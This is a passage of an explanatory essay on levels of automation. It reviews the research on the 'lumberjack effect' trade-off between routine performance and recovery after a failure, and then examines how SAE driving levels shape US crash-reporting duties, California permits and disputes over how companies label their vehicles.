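Four conditions make six pairs. While the automation works, the more automated condition scores better in five pairs and worse in one, the pair of medium and high. Tau is the number of pairs where it scores better minus the number where it scores worse, divided by the total number of pairs, or (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67. After a breakdown, the more automated condition scores better in one pair and worse in five, so tau is (1 − 5) ÷ 6 = −0.67. A tau of 1 would mean that every step up in automation improved the score, and −1 that every step made it worse.

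Tau depends only on the order of the scores, not on how much they differ. If the routine scores had been 60, 60.1, 60.3 and 60.2, tau would still be 0.67, although the improvement would be too small to matter in practice.

Onnasch's team also treated two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant in the original experiment, because few of the experiments had published effect sizes. A large difference can therefore count as a tie if the experiment had too few participants to establish it. This means a correlation of zero can indicate either that automation had no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one.

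### The lumberjack effect

The team averaged the correlations for each outcome. *Situation awareness* is a person's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The last column gives the probability of an average correlation at least this strong if automation had no effect.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
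| Main task after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance and, less clearly, a lower workload. It was also associated with lower awareness and worse performance when people suddenly had to take over. Wickens and his colleagues call this trade-off the *lumberjack effect*, because a taller tree has farther to fall. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of software that helps surgeons navigate during an operation. Surgeons using a more automated version should be faster and more accurate while it works, but an error in it should do more harm.

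The benefits have much stronger support than the costs. The team tested only for effects in the direction it had predicted. This is legitimate when a theory makes a clear prediction, but it halves the probabilities in the table. With the more common test for an effect in either direction, only the probability for routine performance would be below the usual limit of 0.05. Results also varied between experiments. For awareness, five found a loss as automation increased, four found no effect and two found a gain.

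The most useful result for a designer comes from six experiments that compared systems that only provide information with systems that also choose actions. The average correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch's team suggests that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, so a failure harms their performance more when the machine has been choosing for them. The team advises designers to keep operators involved in these choices wherever recovering from a failure is a serious concern.

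That advice is plausible, but only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the figure of −0.90 is an average of two results.

The meta-analysis also casts doubt on the older advice that a medium level of automation is best. Each increase in automation seemed to add some risk, so designers would have to decide how much routine performance to give up for better recovery.

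The effect has since become part of the advice engineers receive. Slides hosted by NASA present it as a general principle and add that a system can reduce the problems by showing people what it is doing.

### Students and professionals

Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Skraaning, a researcher at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, accept that the meta-analysis may help predict performance in simple work. They object to applying it to complex work such as running a power station. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used only students, and one of the other four used military personnel doing a task outside their expertise.

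Jamieson and Skraaning presented the results of these four experiments and added one of their own with nuclear operators. A dash means the experiment did not provide a result for that outcome.

| Participants | Routine performance | After a breakdown | Workload | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel, outside their expertise | −0.82 | – | – | 0 |
| Military personnel, futuristic task | 0 | – | – | 0 |
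| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | 1 | – | – | – |
| Licensed nuclear operators | 0 | – | 0 | 1 |

Nine of the 12 correlations are zero, and the other three don't form a pattern. The published correlations for routine performance average 0.66 for the 12 student experiments that measured it, compared with 0.05 for the four others in the meta-analysis.

However, four experiments are too few to show that the effect disappears among professionals, especially when their results range from −0.82 to 1. Mica Endsley, who has studied situation awareness since the 1980s, pointed out in 2024 that the two military experiments were small, with six participants in one and three at each level of automation in the other. Experiments of that size would usually return a zero even if automation had a moderate effect. She also reads the air traffic experiment differently, as showing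 that controllers did better with an automated aid when it worked.

The data on breakdowns have a bigger gap. Onnasch's team reported that expertise made no difference to the trade-off, but only one of its four experiments with non-students had measured performance after a breakdown. So in 2014, the claim that more automation makes professionals worse at recovering when it fails was mostly extrapolated from students.

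### The drillers' verdict

Jamieson and Skraaning also describe an industry that tried to use levels and gave up. In September 2014 the Society of Petroleum Engineers held a workshop on automating drilling rigs. Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oil-services company Schlumberger, presented two lists of levels, including Sheridan and Verplank's, which the society's drilling-automation group had reviewed over its previous five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone found the idea useful, and nobody said yes.

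Jamieson, who was in the audience, was surprised and asked whether he had understood correctly. Chapman replied that the group considered levels an abstraction not "fit for purpose" in designing drilling automation.

The drillers' experience resembles that of the airlines that dropped rigid levels after training pilots with them, but it is weaker evidence because it comes from one meeting and the people reporting it already doubted levels. The drillers also hadn't tested any predictions about operators. Their verdict shows that a group of engineers gave levels a fair amount of attention and did not find them helpful for design.

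### Whether to refine levels or replace them

Jamieson and Skraaning, like Miller, were responding to the article by the engineer David Kaber that opened the 2018 special issue on levels. Kaber acknowledged that experiments had produced inconsistent results and that researchers should study more realistic work. But he thought researchers should improve the levels and keep using them, because levels are handy and designers have nothing better.

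Kaber wanted levels that describe how people actually respond, and he used the driving levels as an example. Each level's description would cover the division of work and the likely effects on the driver's performance, workload and awareness, both in normal conditions and when something goes wrong. According to EE World's summary of the issue, his Level 3 also gives the person more to do than SAE International's does, particularly in navigation and in monitoring the surroundings and the system.

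A more detailed table would be more useful, but only if someone could fill it in. If each of the four stages of a task has three possible levels, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Measuring four outcomes for each combination in ten kinds of work would take 3,240 entries, before allowing for differences in training or display design. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers will ever have the resources for this. They also think the concept may be flawed, in which case more data would not help. Kaber asks for patience, treating levels as a young idea, but they reply that the idea is 65 years old.

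Their argument is strongest against the claim that designers should keep levels because there is no alternative, since a bad forecast can be worse than none if it persuades people to skip a test. But that is not a reason to ignore levels altogether, because a rough tendency in how operators perform can still suggest what to test first.

Other contributors to the special issue mostly gave levels a smaller role:

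- **Thomas Sheridan**, co-author of the original ten levels, wrote that a science of function allocation may be "an unachievable objective". He expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".
- **Christopher Wickens** defended the approach. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simplifying some parts of the trade-off model and elaborating others can meet some of Kaber's concerns.
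- **Mica Endsley** thought levels useful but wanted a broader model, in which the level is one influence on operators alongside the interface and other features of the design.
- **Mary Cummings**, an engineer who studies autonomous systems, thought levels had no use in design except to classify systems.

Sheridan's doubt carries particular weight because he had more reason than most to defend levels.

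Kaber later gave levels a more modest role. In a 2019 talk, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, he recommended starting with levels while a system is still a concept, to identify possible divisions of work and get a first idea of their effects. Designers would then use other methods for much of the design, including interdependence analysis and observation of people using prototypes. He would still use detailed levels in the next stage of design, based on data from older or comparable systems. This is a sensible way to use an uncertain prediction, because engineers can still discover that it was wrong before the system goes into service.

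### A stuck valve in a nuclear plant

The experiment that Jamieson and Skraaning added to the table became the centre of the dispute. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) describes it more fully. Eight crews of licensed operators worked in a simulator that reproduced a nuclear plant's control room and processes. A computerised system helped them carry out written procedures at four degrees of automation, starting from manual.

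Each crew began by testing the plant's pressure relief system, which took about half an hour and involved opening and closing 16 small valves. One of these failed and left a larger relief valve stuck open. The simulator then produced a disturbance, such as a leak, and later an automatic shutdown of the reactor. Each time, the crew had to close a separate valve quickly to avoid losing coolant.

The lumberjack effect implies that crews with more automation would have less awareness, a lower workload and more trouble with the failure. Instead, their measured awareness rose, and automation accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in awareness. Workload did not change significantly, and neither did performance after the failure.

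Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their most important objection was that the valve failed but the automation, the procedure system, never did. The test was like studying how drivers handle a closed road that their navigation system knows about, rather than how they cope when the system sends them the wrong way. A better navigation system should help with a closed road, so good performance there is little evidence of what happens when the system itself is wrong.

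This is a fair objection to the broad conclusion that the lumberjack effect does not apply to complex work. But operators also have to deal with failures of the equipment that automation controls, and the stuck valve did stop the procedure system from moving to its next step. Endsley, who otherwise sided with Wickens, considered the valve a realistic example of the failures operators face.

The awareness result has a different weakness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important measurements such as pressures or temperatures had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Endsley added that by the end of a scenario, the operators might already have worked out what had happened. In her own method, the simulation stops without warning,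 the screens go blank and people answer questions about the current situation.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered in 2024 that the stuck valve had challenged the crews throughout the scenario, so the questionnaire was not about one event they had forgotten. They also said that nobody had fully validated any measure of awareness for this kind of work, and that stopping a realistic simulation disrupts it. These are good reasons for choosing a questionnaire, but they don't show that it measured the awareness an operator needs during an emergency, so the rise in measured awareness is weak evidence that automation helped.

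The lack of an effect on performance is more informative, although eight crews is a small sample. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusions and analysed a larger set of results that included two more scenarios. They again found no significant effect on response time or performance. They calculated that this analysis had a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for, but it could have missed a smaller one.

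The operators' opinions support the opposite conclusion. Crews using more automation reported more difficulty working with the system and staying involved in the task, as expected from the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues thought these answers deserved more weight. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the crews' unfamiliarity with the automation, or dislike of it, could also explain them. Still, experienced operators may notice a danger that doesn't show up in a few simulated emergencies, so their answers are a good reason to test further.

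The two sides also disagreed over what the study had measured. The 2018 commentary lists the zero for performance as a result about routine work. In the 2020 article, Jamieson and Skraaning say that it is a result about failure and that they did not measure routine performance. Without that measure, the experiment can't show whether better routine work came with worse recovery, which is the central claim of the lumberjack effect.

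### Accidents and averages

Endsley's 2024 criticism also drew on accidents. She sorted 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents that Gawron had collected, and judged that 58 per cent involved crews who had lost track of the situation. This shows that trained professionals can lose awareness at work, not only students in a laboratory.

A list of accidents doesn't show that crews get worse at recovering from failures as the level of automation rises, because it leaves out the flights on which crews noticed a failure and dealt with it, and those on which automation prevented an accident. To find out, someone would have to compare how often crews recover at different levels.

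Endsley also argued that the lumberjack effect is probabilistic, so a few contrary experiments don't refute it. She is right. Similarly, smoking causes lung cancer even though many smokers never get it. Endsley listed several factors that could change the size of the effect, including competing tasks, training, the type of work and how clearly the display shows what the automation is doing.

Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the model makes a general prediction about the effects of more automation, and that its supporters should either show that the prediction holds in realistic work or change the model. They also denied that their crews had only one task, since the operators had to watch for other problems while dealing with the valve.

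Endsley's list supports the lumberjack effect but weakens the case for a look-up table, because if training and displays can remove most of the effect, an engineer who knows only the level can't tell how operators will perform. The level may be one useful input to a larger model, as Endsley proposed in 2018, but the engineer would also need to know about the people, the task and the interface.

### Finding the level of real work

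A look-up table also requires the designer to know a system's level. In the laboratory, the experimenter sets it. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe how hard it was to determine the level when they returned to data from a 1998 experiment in a nuclear simulator.

Two process experts and a nuclear engineer designed six realistic scenarios and classified them by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning then tried to confirm the classification from records of what the automatic devices and operators did. They subtracted the number of manual actions from the number of automatic ones, then used the time each took, then combined counts and times. None of the calculations reproduced the experts' classification, and they could give a scenario almost any level by choosing a suitable formula.

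Suppose, for example, that a controller holds the water level in a tank steady for an hour while an operator makes 20 quick adjustments elsewhere. The work is mostly automatic if measured by time but mostly manual if measured by number of actions. If a designer can't decide which level of autonomy the job has, there is no way to look up how that level affects the operator's performance.

The same slides report two more studies from nuclear simulators:

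- In a 2009 experiment, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers found 17 cases in which crews had probably lost track of events, but after examining them concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent.
- In an experiment from 2002, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, awareness or performance after a failure. One slide says that the participants were mostly engineers, while another lists them as licensed operators, so it is uncertain evidence about professionals.

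Evidence from another control setting favours more automation. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues found that participants reported less workload as the level rose, during both disruptions and normal running, and that performance varied least between people at the highest level. They add that a middle level may provide much of the benefit at lower cost. A disruption is not necessarily a failure of the automation, so this result is compatible with the lumberjack effect, but it gives designers reason not to expect high automation to make every emergency harder.

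In cars, even a single level doesn't have a consistent effect. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some earlier studies of partly automated driving found that drivers' workload moved away from the ideal, while others found it much the same as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more. All these drivers had to keep watching the road, so the differences must come from something other than who was responsible for watching it.

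### Using an uncertain prediction

Adding automation often helps while it works, but the student experiments justify a warning that it may make people worse at taking over when it fails, especially when they no longer choose the actions. Engineers should therefore include failures in every test and measure how operators recover as well as how they perform when the automation works.

Suppose a design team is choosing between two designs for a control system, and the lumberjack effect suggests that the less automated one will be safer after a failure. The team should build simple prototypes of both, have trained operators use them, and cause several kinds of failure without warning. If the operators recover equally well with both, the team has no reason to give up the advantages of the more automated design because of an average from experiments with students. If they recover badly with the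 more automated design, the team can change the display or the training before deciding to reduce the automation.

Levels can also work in law without predicting how operators perform. Lawmakers can make a manufacturer responsible while a Level 3 system is driving without predicting how alert the person in the driver's seat will be. They need evidence about people only when the law relies on them, for example by assuming that someone who has been reading can take over the car within ten seconds. Regulators should test that assumption with real drivers and the actual warning, even if every student experiment supports the lumberjack effect.

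## What simple categories do for regulators

A level can determine whether a carmaker has to report a crash, even if it is a poor guide to how alert a driver will be. Once someone classifies a system, legal duties depend on which side of a threshold its level falls.

Simple categories let police officers and clerks apply rules without deciding how autonomous a car really is. If a car runs a red light in California while software is steering, the penalty depends on its level. In a Level 2 car, the person in the driver's seat had to watch the road and gets the ticket. A Level 4 taxi with nobody in that seat has no driver to fine, but since 1 July 2026 a police officer can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, as the law firm Covington explains in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The taxi's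 maker also needed a state permit before putting the car on the road, and it must report more kinds of crash to the federal government than the maker of a Level 2 car.

### Rules and standards

Louis Kaplow, a legal economist at Harvard, analysed the choice behind such laws in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A *rule* settles in advance what the law requires, while a *standard* states a general aim and leaves an official or judge to decide afterwards what it required in each case. A landlord who bans dogs over 10 kilograms has made a rule, and one who bans dogs "likely to disturb the neighbours" has set a standard.

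A landlord's weight limit for dogs takes more thought to write than a ban on disturbance, because he has to choose a number that suits dogs he has never met. Any tenant with bathroom scales can then apply it. But the limit will wrongly keep out a placid greyhound and let in a terrier that barks all night. The ban on disturbance is quick to write and could give the right result for both dogs, but someone has to investigate every dog.

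A lawmaker has to write a law only once, but officials and the public have to apply it every time a case comes up. Kaplow therefore concluded that rules suit situations that arise often, and standards suit rare and varied ones. He also pointed out that a rule can be detailed. The landlord's weight limit leads to mistakes because it is simple. The landlord could instead write three pages on breed, age and barking, which would lead to fewer mistakes but take longer to write and apply. A detailed autonomy profile could also serve as a legal rule, if regulators were willing to do the extra work of writing and applying it.

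For example, a regulator that wants crash reports from cars that drive themselves could demand them for every system at Level 3 or above, or for any system that "does enough of the driving to need public oversight".

| | Category (Level 3 or above) | Standard ("enough of the driving") |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the law, once | $2,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Deciding whether the law covers a crash | $50 | $1,500 |
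| Share of crashes decided wrongly | 4% | 1% |
| Average harm from a wrong decision | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Under the category, each crash costs $50 to decide plus an average of $200 in harm from mistakes, or $250. Under the standard, it costs $1,500 plus $50, or $1,550. For 10,000 crashes, including the cost of writing each rule, the category costs $4.5 million and the standard costs $15.7 million, even though the category leads to 400 wrong decisions and the standard to only 100. The category becomes cheaper after about 1,385 crashes, when its saving of $1,300 per crash has covered the extra $1.8 million spent on writing it.

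The standard becomes cheaper than the category if mistakes are serious. If each wrong decision did $100,000 of harm, the category would cost $42.5 million and the standard $25.2 million. A crude category is therefore a good way to decide whether a company must fill in a form, but not whether its cars are safe enough for a motorway. US law roughly follows this division. It uses a category to determine who must report crashes, and a standard, whether a defect poses an "unreasonable risk" to safety, to determine whether the maker must recall the cars.

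### The federal crash-reporting order

The reporting rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, first issued the order in 2021. It applies only to the companies it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026. NHTSA avoided much of the work of writing its own categories by giving each of Levels 1 to 5 the same meaning as in the April 2021 edition of J3016, whose definitions engineers had already debated for years.

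A company must report a crash on a public road if its system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the end of it. This includes a crash in which the car hands control back to the driver two seconds before impact. The reporting requirements then depend on the system's level.

| What happened in the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an air bag going off, or a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
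| A vehicle needed towing, with none of the above | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, after another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

A company that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day. The order does not cover Level 1 systems.

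In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice renewing the scheme, NHTSA says it asks for more from Levels 3 to 5 because those systems do all of the driving within their design domain and so warrant closer oversight. That is a sensible reason to draw a line between Levels 2 and 3, and it doesn't depend on Level 3 being more advanced.

The order needs very little of the scale. It treats Levels 3, 4 and 5 as one group, "automated driving systems", and according to the notice, NHTSA can ask for the specific SAE level later if it investigates. The order would work just as well with two named categories, one for systems that a driver must supervise and one for systems that do all the driving. The strongest legal use of levels is therefore compatible with the demand to keep the categories and drop the numbers.

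Crash reporting is also fairly cheap. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) estimate that a report takes a company two hours and $252.59 in staff time. NHTSA expects 9,574 reports and updates a year, which would cost the companies about $2.4 million, and it expects to spend about $700,000 reading them. It plans to handle three-quarters of the reports in 15 minutes each. These figures cover filing and reading reports but not arguing about which crashes count. The reporting order is designed to keep such arguments rare, and NHTSA says its broad definition of a crash limits the need for companies to make "subjective judgment calls".

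### What regulators would lose

Before 2021, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency received few timely notices of crashes, and those it did receive were "generally inconsistent across manufacturers". Reports under an older early-warning scheme came in only every three months, didn't identify cars with automated features, and covered a death only if somebody had already claimed that a defect was to blame. So a carmaker could know that its software had been steering in a fatal crash and have no duty to tell the agency.

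NHTSA could require crash reports without using levels by listing the products covered. It would then have to revise the list for every new product, and companies would argue over each addition. It could also require reports on every crash of every car and sort them itself, at enormous expense. A shared category lets it write one order that covers a Honda, a Tesla and a robotaxi from a company founded after the order was written.

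People outside the agency use the reports too. State officials depend on them, and AAMVA, the association of motor vehicle administrators, calls the order the "primary structured mechanism" through which NHTSA gets mandatory data on these crashes. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues built a public dashboard from government data on robotaxi crashes. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) uses the dashboard to report that Waymo had 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 up to early October. It also reports that the Waymo was standing still in 82 of the 186 crashes.

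The industry's opposition is further evidence that the reports matter. Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*, relaying a Reuters investigation from late 2024, says that NHTSA had used the data in investigations involving six companies. It also cites sources close to Tesla's executives who said that the company "despises" the requirement. Advisers to the incoming president recommended repealing it. NHTSA narrowed the order in 2025 but kept it, and in 2026 it rejected a suggestion to drop Level 2 systems from it, saying that reports on them had informed numerous investigations. The agency now plans to make the order a permanent regulation. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* also calls mandatory reporting essential to the agency's safety work.

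The order makes companies' crash reports comparable, but not their safety records. Companies don't have to state how many miles their cars drove, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Cars also differ in how much data they send their makers. If a car sends data after every crash, its maker learns of the crash and reports it, but the owner of a simpler car may never mention that the steering assistant was on. Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes that companies had reported by late 2024, but the law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Reuters that Tesla also had more cars with such systems on the road than other companies and collected more data from them. NHTSA warns that it did not design the scheme for "apples-to-apples" scorecards.

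The public also can't see everything in the reports. Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, the narrative of the crash, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe how little readers can learn from the redacted records. Critics such as Stayton and Stilgoe want companies to publish more about the conditions in which their systems work, and whether the car was inside its domain is information of that kind. Where the law allows, NHTSA could stop accepting requests to withhold it without changing the categories.

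NHTSA has also rejected proposals for different or finer categories. One would have based duties on how people use a vehicle, such as for commercial ride-hailing, and another would have sorted crashes by more detailed types of design domain. The agency replied that these changes would require an overhaul or complicate the form, and that it could ask for details when it investigated. NHTSA is making the trade-off Kaplow describes, since it accepts a crude category for thousands of routine reports and reserves careful judgement for the few cases that seem to need it.

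### California's permits

The threshold between Levels 2 and 3 has larger consequences in California, where a company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test or operate a Level 3, 4 or 5 system on public roads, but not a Level 2 system. In April 2026 the DMV adopted new rules that opened the permit system to heavy trucks for the first time. In *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the DMV describes the rules as the most comprehensive in the country.

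A company that needs a permit must first test with a safety driver, then without one, before it may apply to deploy its vehicles (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, so a robotaxi company drives at least 100,000 test miles and a truck company at least a million.

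A robotaxi can be SAE Level 4 at every permit stage, because the stages depend on whether a person is at the wheel and whether the company is still testing. The level determines whether a vehicle enters the permit system, and other simple categories, such as its weight and stage of testing, determine how regulators handle it there.

The DMV can also act on its own judgement, as it did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways over the construction-zone incidents. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) quotes the department's reason, that the company's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety". To reach that conclusion, the DMV had to look at what one company's cars had done on one type of road, because their level of autonomy could not have shown it. It still let the same cars carry passengers on city streets. The category had already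 made Waymo a permit holder, which gave the department a simple way to act.

### One car under two labels

A bright line works only if people can tell which side of it a system is on. Under J3016, a feature's level depends on what the manufacturer designed it to do, so the company that would bear the duties also supplies the information that determines whether they apply.

Tesla reported eight crashes of its Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, under two categories, according to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026), a Vietnamese news report on data that NHTSA published on 16 November 2026. Four crashes involved cars in Tesla's Austin robotaxi service, which the company reported as automated driving systems. The other four involved test cars with steering wheels and human drivers, which it reported as Level 2.

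AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), an article that its staff wrote with AI and then edited, reports that the four robotaxi crashes happened at 5 miles per hour or less and hurt nobody. In one, the car drove into a flooded pothole in a car park, and in another, a pickup truck hit the car from behind. The Level 2 group included a collision at 53 miles per hour in Philadelphia and two crashes with minor injuries. Someone who read only the file on automated systems would have seen only the four low-speed crashes.

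The two groups also have different reporting duties. As described, none of the four robotaxi crashes would have had to be reported if the car had been Level 2, unless an air bag went off. If Tesla had called every Cybercab Level 2, the public record might have included none of the robotaxi service's crashes.

It is hard to tell whether Tesla used the right label for the test cars. Like J3016, the federal order classifies a prototype by what its maker intends it to become, even with a safety operator on board. A Cybercab being used to test its future driverless software in Philadelphia would seem to fit that description. But if the test driver was using the supervised software that Tesla sells to customers, Level 2 could be correct. The narratives might show which software was in use, but Tesla had them redacted in all four reports.

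NHTSA says that under earlier versions of the order, some companies reported Level 2 systems as automated and others reported automated systems as Level 2, and that it is working with them to correct the records. Errors in both directions look more like confusion than strategy, since a company trying to avoid duties would not choose the stricter category.

Avoiding paperwork is, by itself, a weak reason for a company to mislabel a system as Level 2. NHTSA expects about 5,425 crashes a year involving automated systems, and expects 2,615 of them (48 per cent) to be reportable only because they caused property damage. Relabelling a system as Level 2 would remove those reports. The average company would file 39 fewer reports a year and, at $252.59 each, save less than $10,000. Avoiding bad publicity might be worth more, and avoiding a permit system that requires 100,000 miles of testing certainly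 could be.

### Uber's sixteen cars

In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos, with an engineer at the wheel but no testing permit. California required a permit to test autonomous vehicles, which it defined as those that could drive without a person controlling or monitoring them. Uber argued that its cars fell outside this definition because an engineer had to monitor them all the time. It compared them to Teslas using Autopilot, which needed no permit.

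The DMV disagreed and told Uber to stop. A week after the launch it revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona. The company obtained a California permit the following March.

Uber was right that its Volvos were driven much like a Tesla on Autopilot. In both, software steered while a person watched the road, and a bystander could not have told which car needed a permit. But Uber was developing a taxi that would need no driver. The DMV's position also made practical sense. If having a safety driver exempted a car from the permit system, the state could not supervise tests until the company removed the driver, when a mistake is most dangerous.

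That answer makes the company's purpose decisive, and Uber's was obvious because the company advertised it. A harder case arose a few years later, when Tesla began letting customers try software that drove on city streets. Tesla told the DMV that the feature was Level 2 and would need constant supervision, while its chief executive was promising the public that its cars would drive themselves.

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objected in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation and Trust* (2022) that this arrangement could let a company escape the rules for testing automated vehicles by calling its unfinished system driver assistance. They argued that a regulator should look at all the evidence of what the company is building, including its public promises, and not just at the level it declares.

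This argument is partly persuasive, since a permit system offers little protection if applicants can avoid it by changing a word. But a company can honestly sell a supervised product today and hope to make it driverless in ten years. If that hope were enough to require a testing permit, even a basic motorway assistant would need one whenever its maker had such ambitions. The DMV would have to decide when an ambition becomes a test, which is the kind of judgement a bright line is meant to avoid.

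### When the label blames the driver

Marc Canellas and Rachel Haga studied how people work with automation in aviation and the military. In *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020), they argue that the levels let manufacturers blame drivers for failures the manufacturers could have foreseen.

Canellas and Haga begin with Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in March 2018 when his Tesla hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California. Tesla said the crash could have happened only if Huang was not paying attention, although the car had warned him several times. Canellas and Haga reply that designers should expect inattention. Engineers have known since the 1950s that people cannot watch a machine for long when they rarely have to intervene, and Level 2 gives drivers that job. It leaves them whatever the software doesn't do, whether or not a person can do it.

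They compare the driver to someone whose work partner has the only copy of the instructions. The partner may stop at any moment without notice, and if the job then goes wrong, the other person takes all the blame.

The legal part of Canellas and Haga's argument concerns foreseeability. As they describe US law, a court can hold a designer liable if scientists already knew of a systematic link between the kind of accident that occurred and a precaution the designer did not take. They think nearly 70 years of research on supervising automation establishes such a link for Level 2. They may be overconfident about how a court would treat a particular crash, where the warnings, the driver's behaviour and the design of the road also matter. But they are right about their central point, that a definition making the driver responsible for watching the road does not show that drivers can do it.

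Regulators could accept Canellas and Haga's whole argument and still keep the levels. Canellas and Haga object to a type of car in which software steers and a person must supervise, which they call "Level 2". A regulator who agreed with them could require every Level 2 car to check where its driver is looking, or ban Level 2 systems from roads they were not designed for, and both laws would need the category. Their argument undermines the practice, common in US states when they wrote, of leaving everything below Level 3 without formal regulation.

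A Level 2 label also doesn't have to settle who is at fault, because the manufacturer can be responsible for a defect even when the driver is responsible for watching the road. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the driver told investigators he had been asleep with the company's Full Self-Driving system on, though investigators had not confirmed this. The highway patrol said driver assistance does not relieve drivers of responsibility. NHTSA was meanwhile investigating whether the same system, in an estimated 3.2 million cars, recognises when glare or dust is blinding its cameras and warns the driver.

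### Who should assign the level

Defenders of categories can reply that most of these failures come from letting manufacturers classify their own vehicles. Food labels are considered useful, and a company's intentions don't determine whether its product counts as "organic." If a regulator could check and overrule a company's label, Tesla's test cars and Uber's Volvos would be ordinary enforcement problems.

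The reply is largely right about misdeclared systems, but a level is harder to check than a food label, which an inspector can verify by testing the food for pesticide. As long as the legal category depends on design intent, which a test drive can't reveal, outside inspectors have to read plans, contracts and advertisements.

Federal policy is not moving towards independent checks of the label. In 2026 NHTSA rejected proposals for outside verification of crash reports, because verification would delay the reports and add to their cost. In June it withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It is instead planning performance tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable", according to a rulemaking entry from the Office of Management and Budget. Jonathan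 Morrison, who heads NHTSA, wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether their vehicles comply, as Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*. Such tests could show whether an automated car handles a construction zone, but not whether the company had put the car in the right category.

A better remedy is to base the category on facts that an outsider can observe. A regulator could ask whether the manufacturer tells the person in the driver's seat that they may stop watching the road. If it does, the system is classed as automated and the manufacturer takes on the duties. If it doesn't, the system is classed as driver assistance, and the regulator can check whether the car does enough to keep the driver watching. A company could still choose its category, but it would have to tell customers the same thing it told the government about whether they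 must watch the road.

Test vehicles need a separate criterion because their drivers must always keep watch. Widen and Koopman offered one in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023), a proposal for state liability law. They sharply criticize how the SAE levels work in law, but their replacement still sorts vehicles into four categories by operating mode: conventional, supervisory, autonomous or testing. Testing has its own mode so that the company, rather than the driver, is responsible for what an unfinished system does.

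Regulators can also make the label matter less. Under the federal order, a company must report a fatal crash within five days whether the system is Level 2 or Level 4, so it gains nothing in those cases by choosing the lower level. The label affects only the reporting of minor crashes. It matters much more in California, where systems above Level 2 fall under a full permit system and Level 2 systems need no permit. If the state asked companies testing advanced Level 2 systems in cities for a simple registration and basic safety data, a wrong label would do less harm and companies would have less reason to use one.

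None of these remedies helps with differences within a category, such as those between a slow shuttle and a robotaxi that are both Level 4. This is true even where a government official can decide the category, as in Britain. The regulator still has to set conditions for each vehicle and change them when problems emerge, such as cars driving into roadworks.

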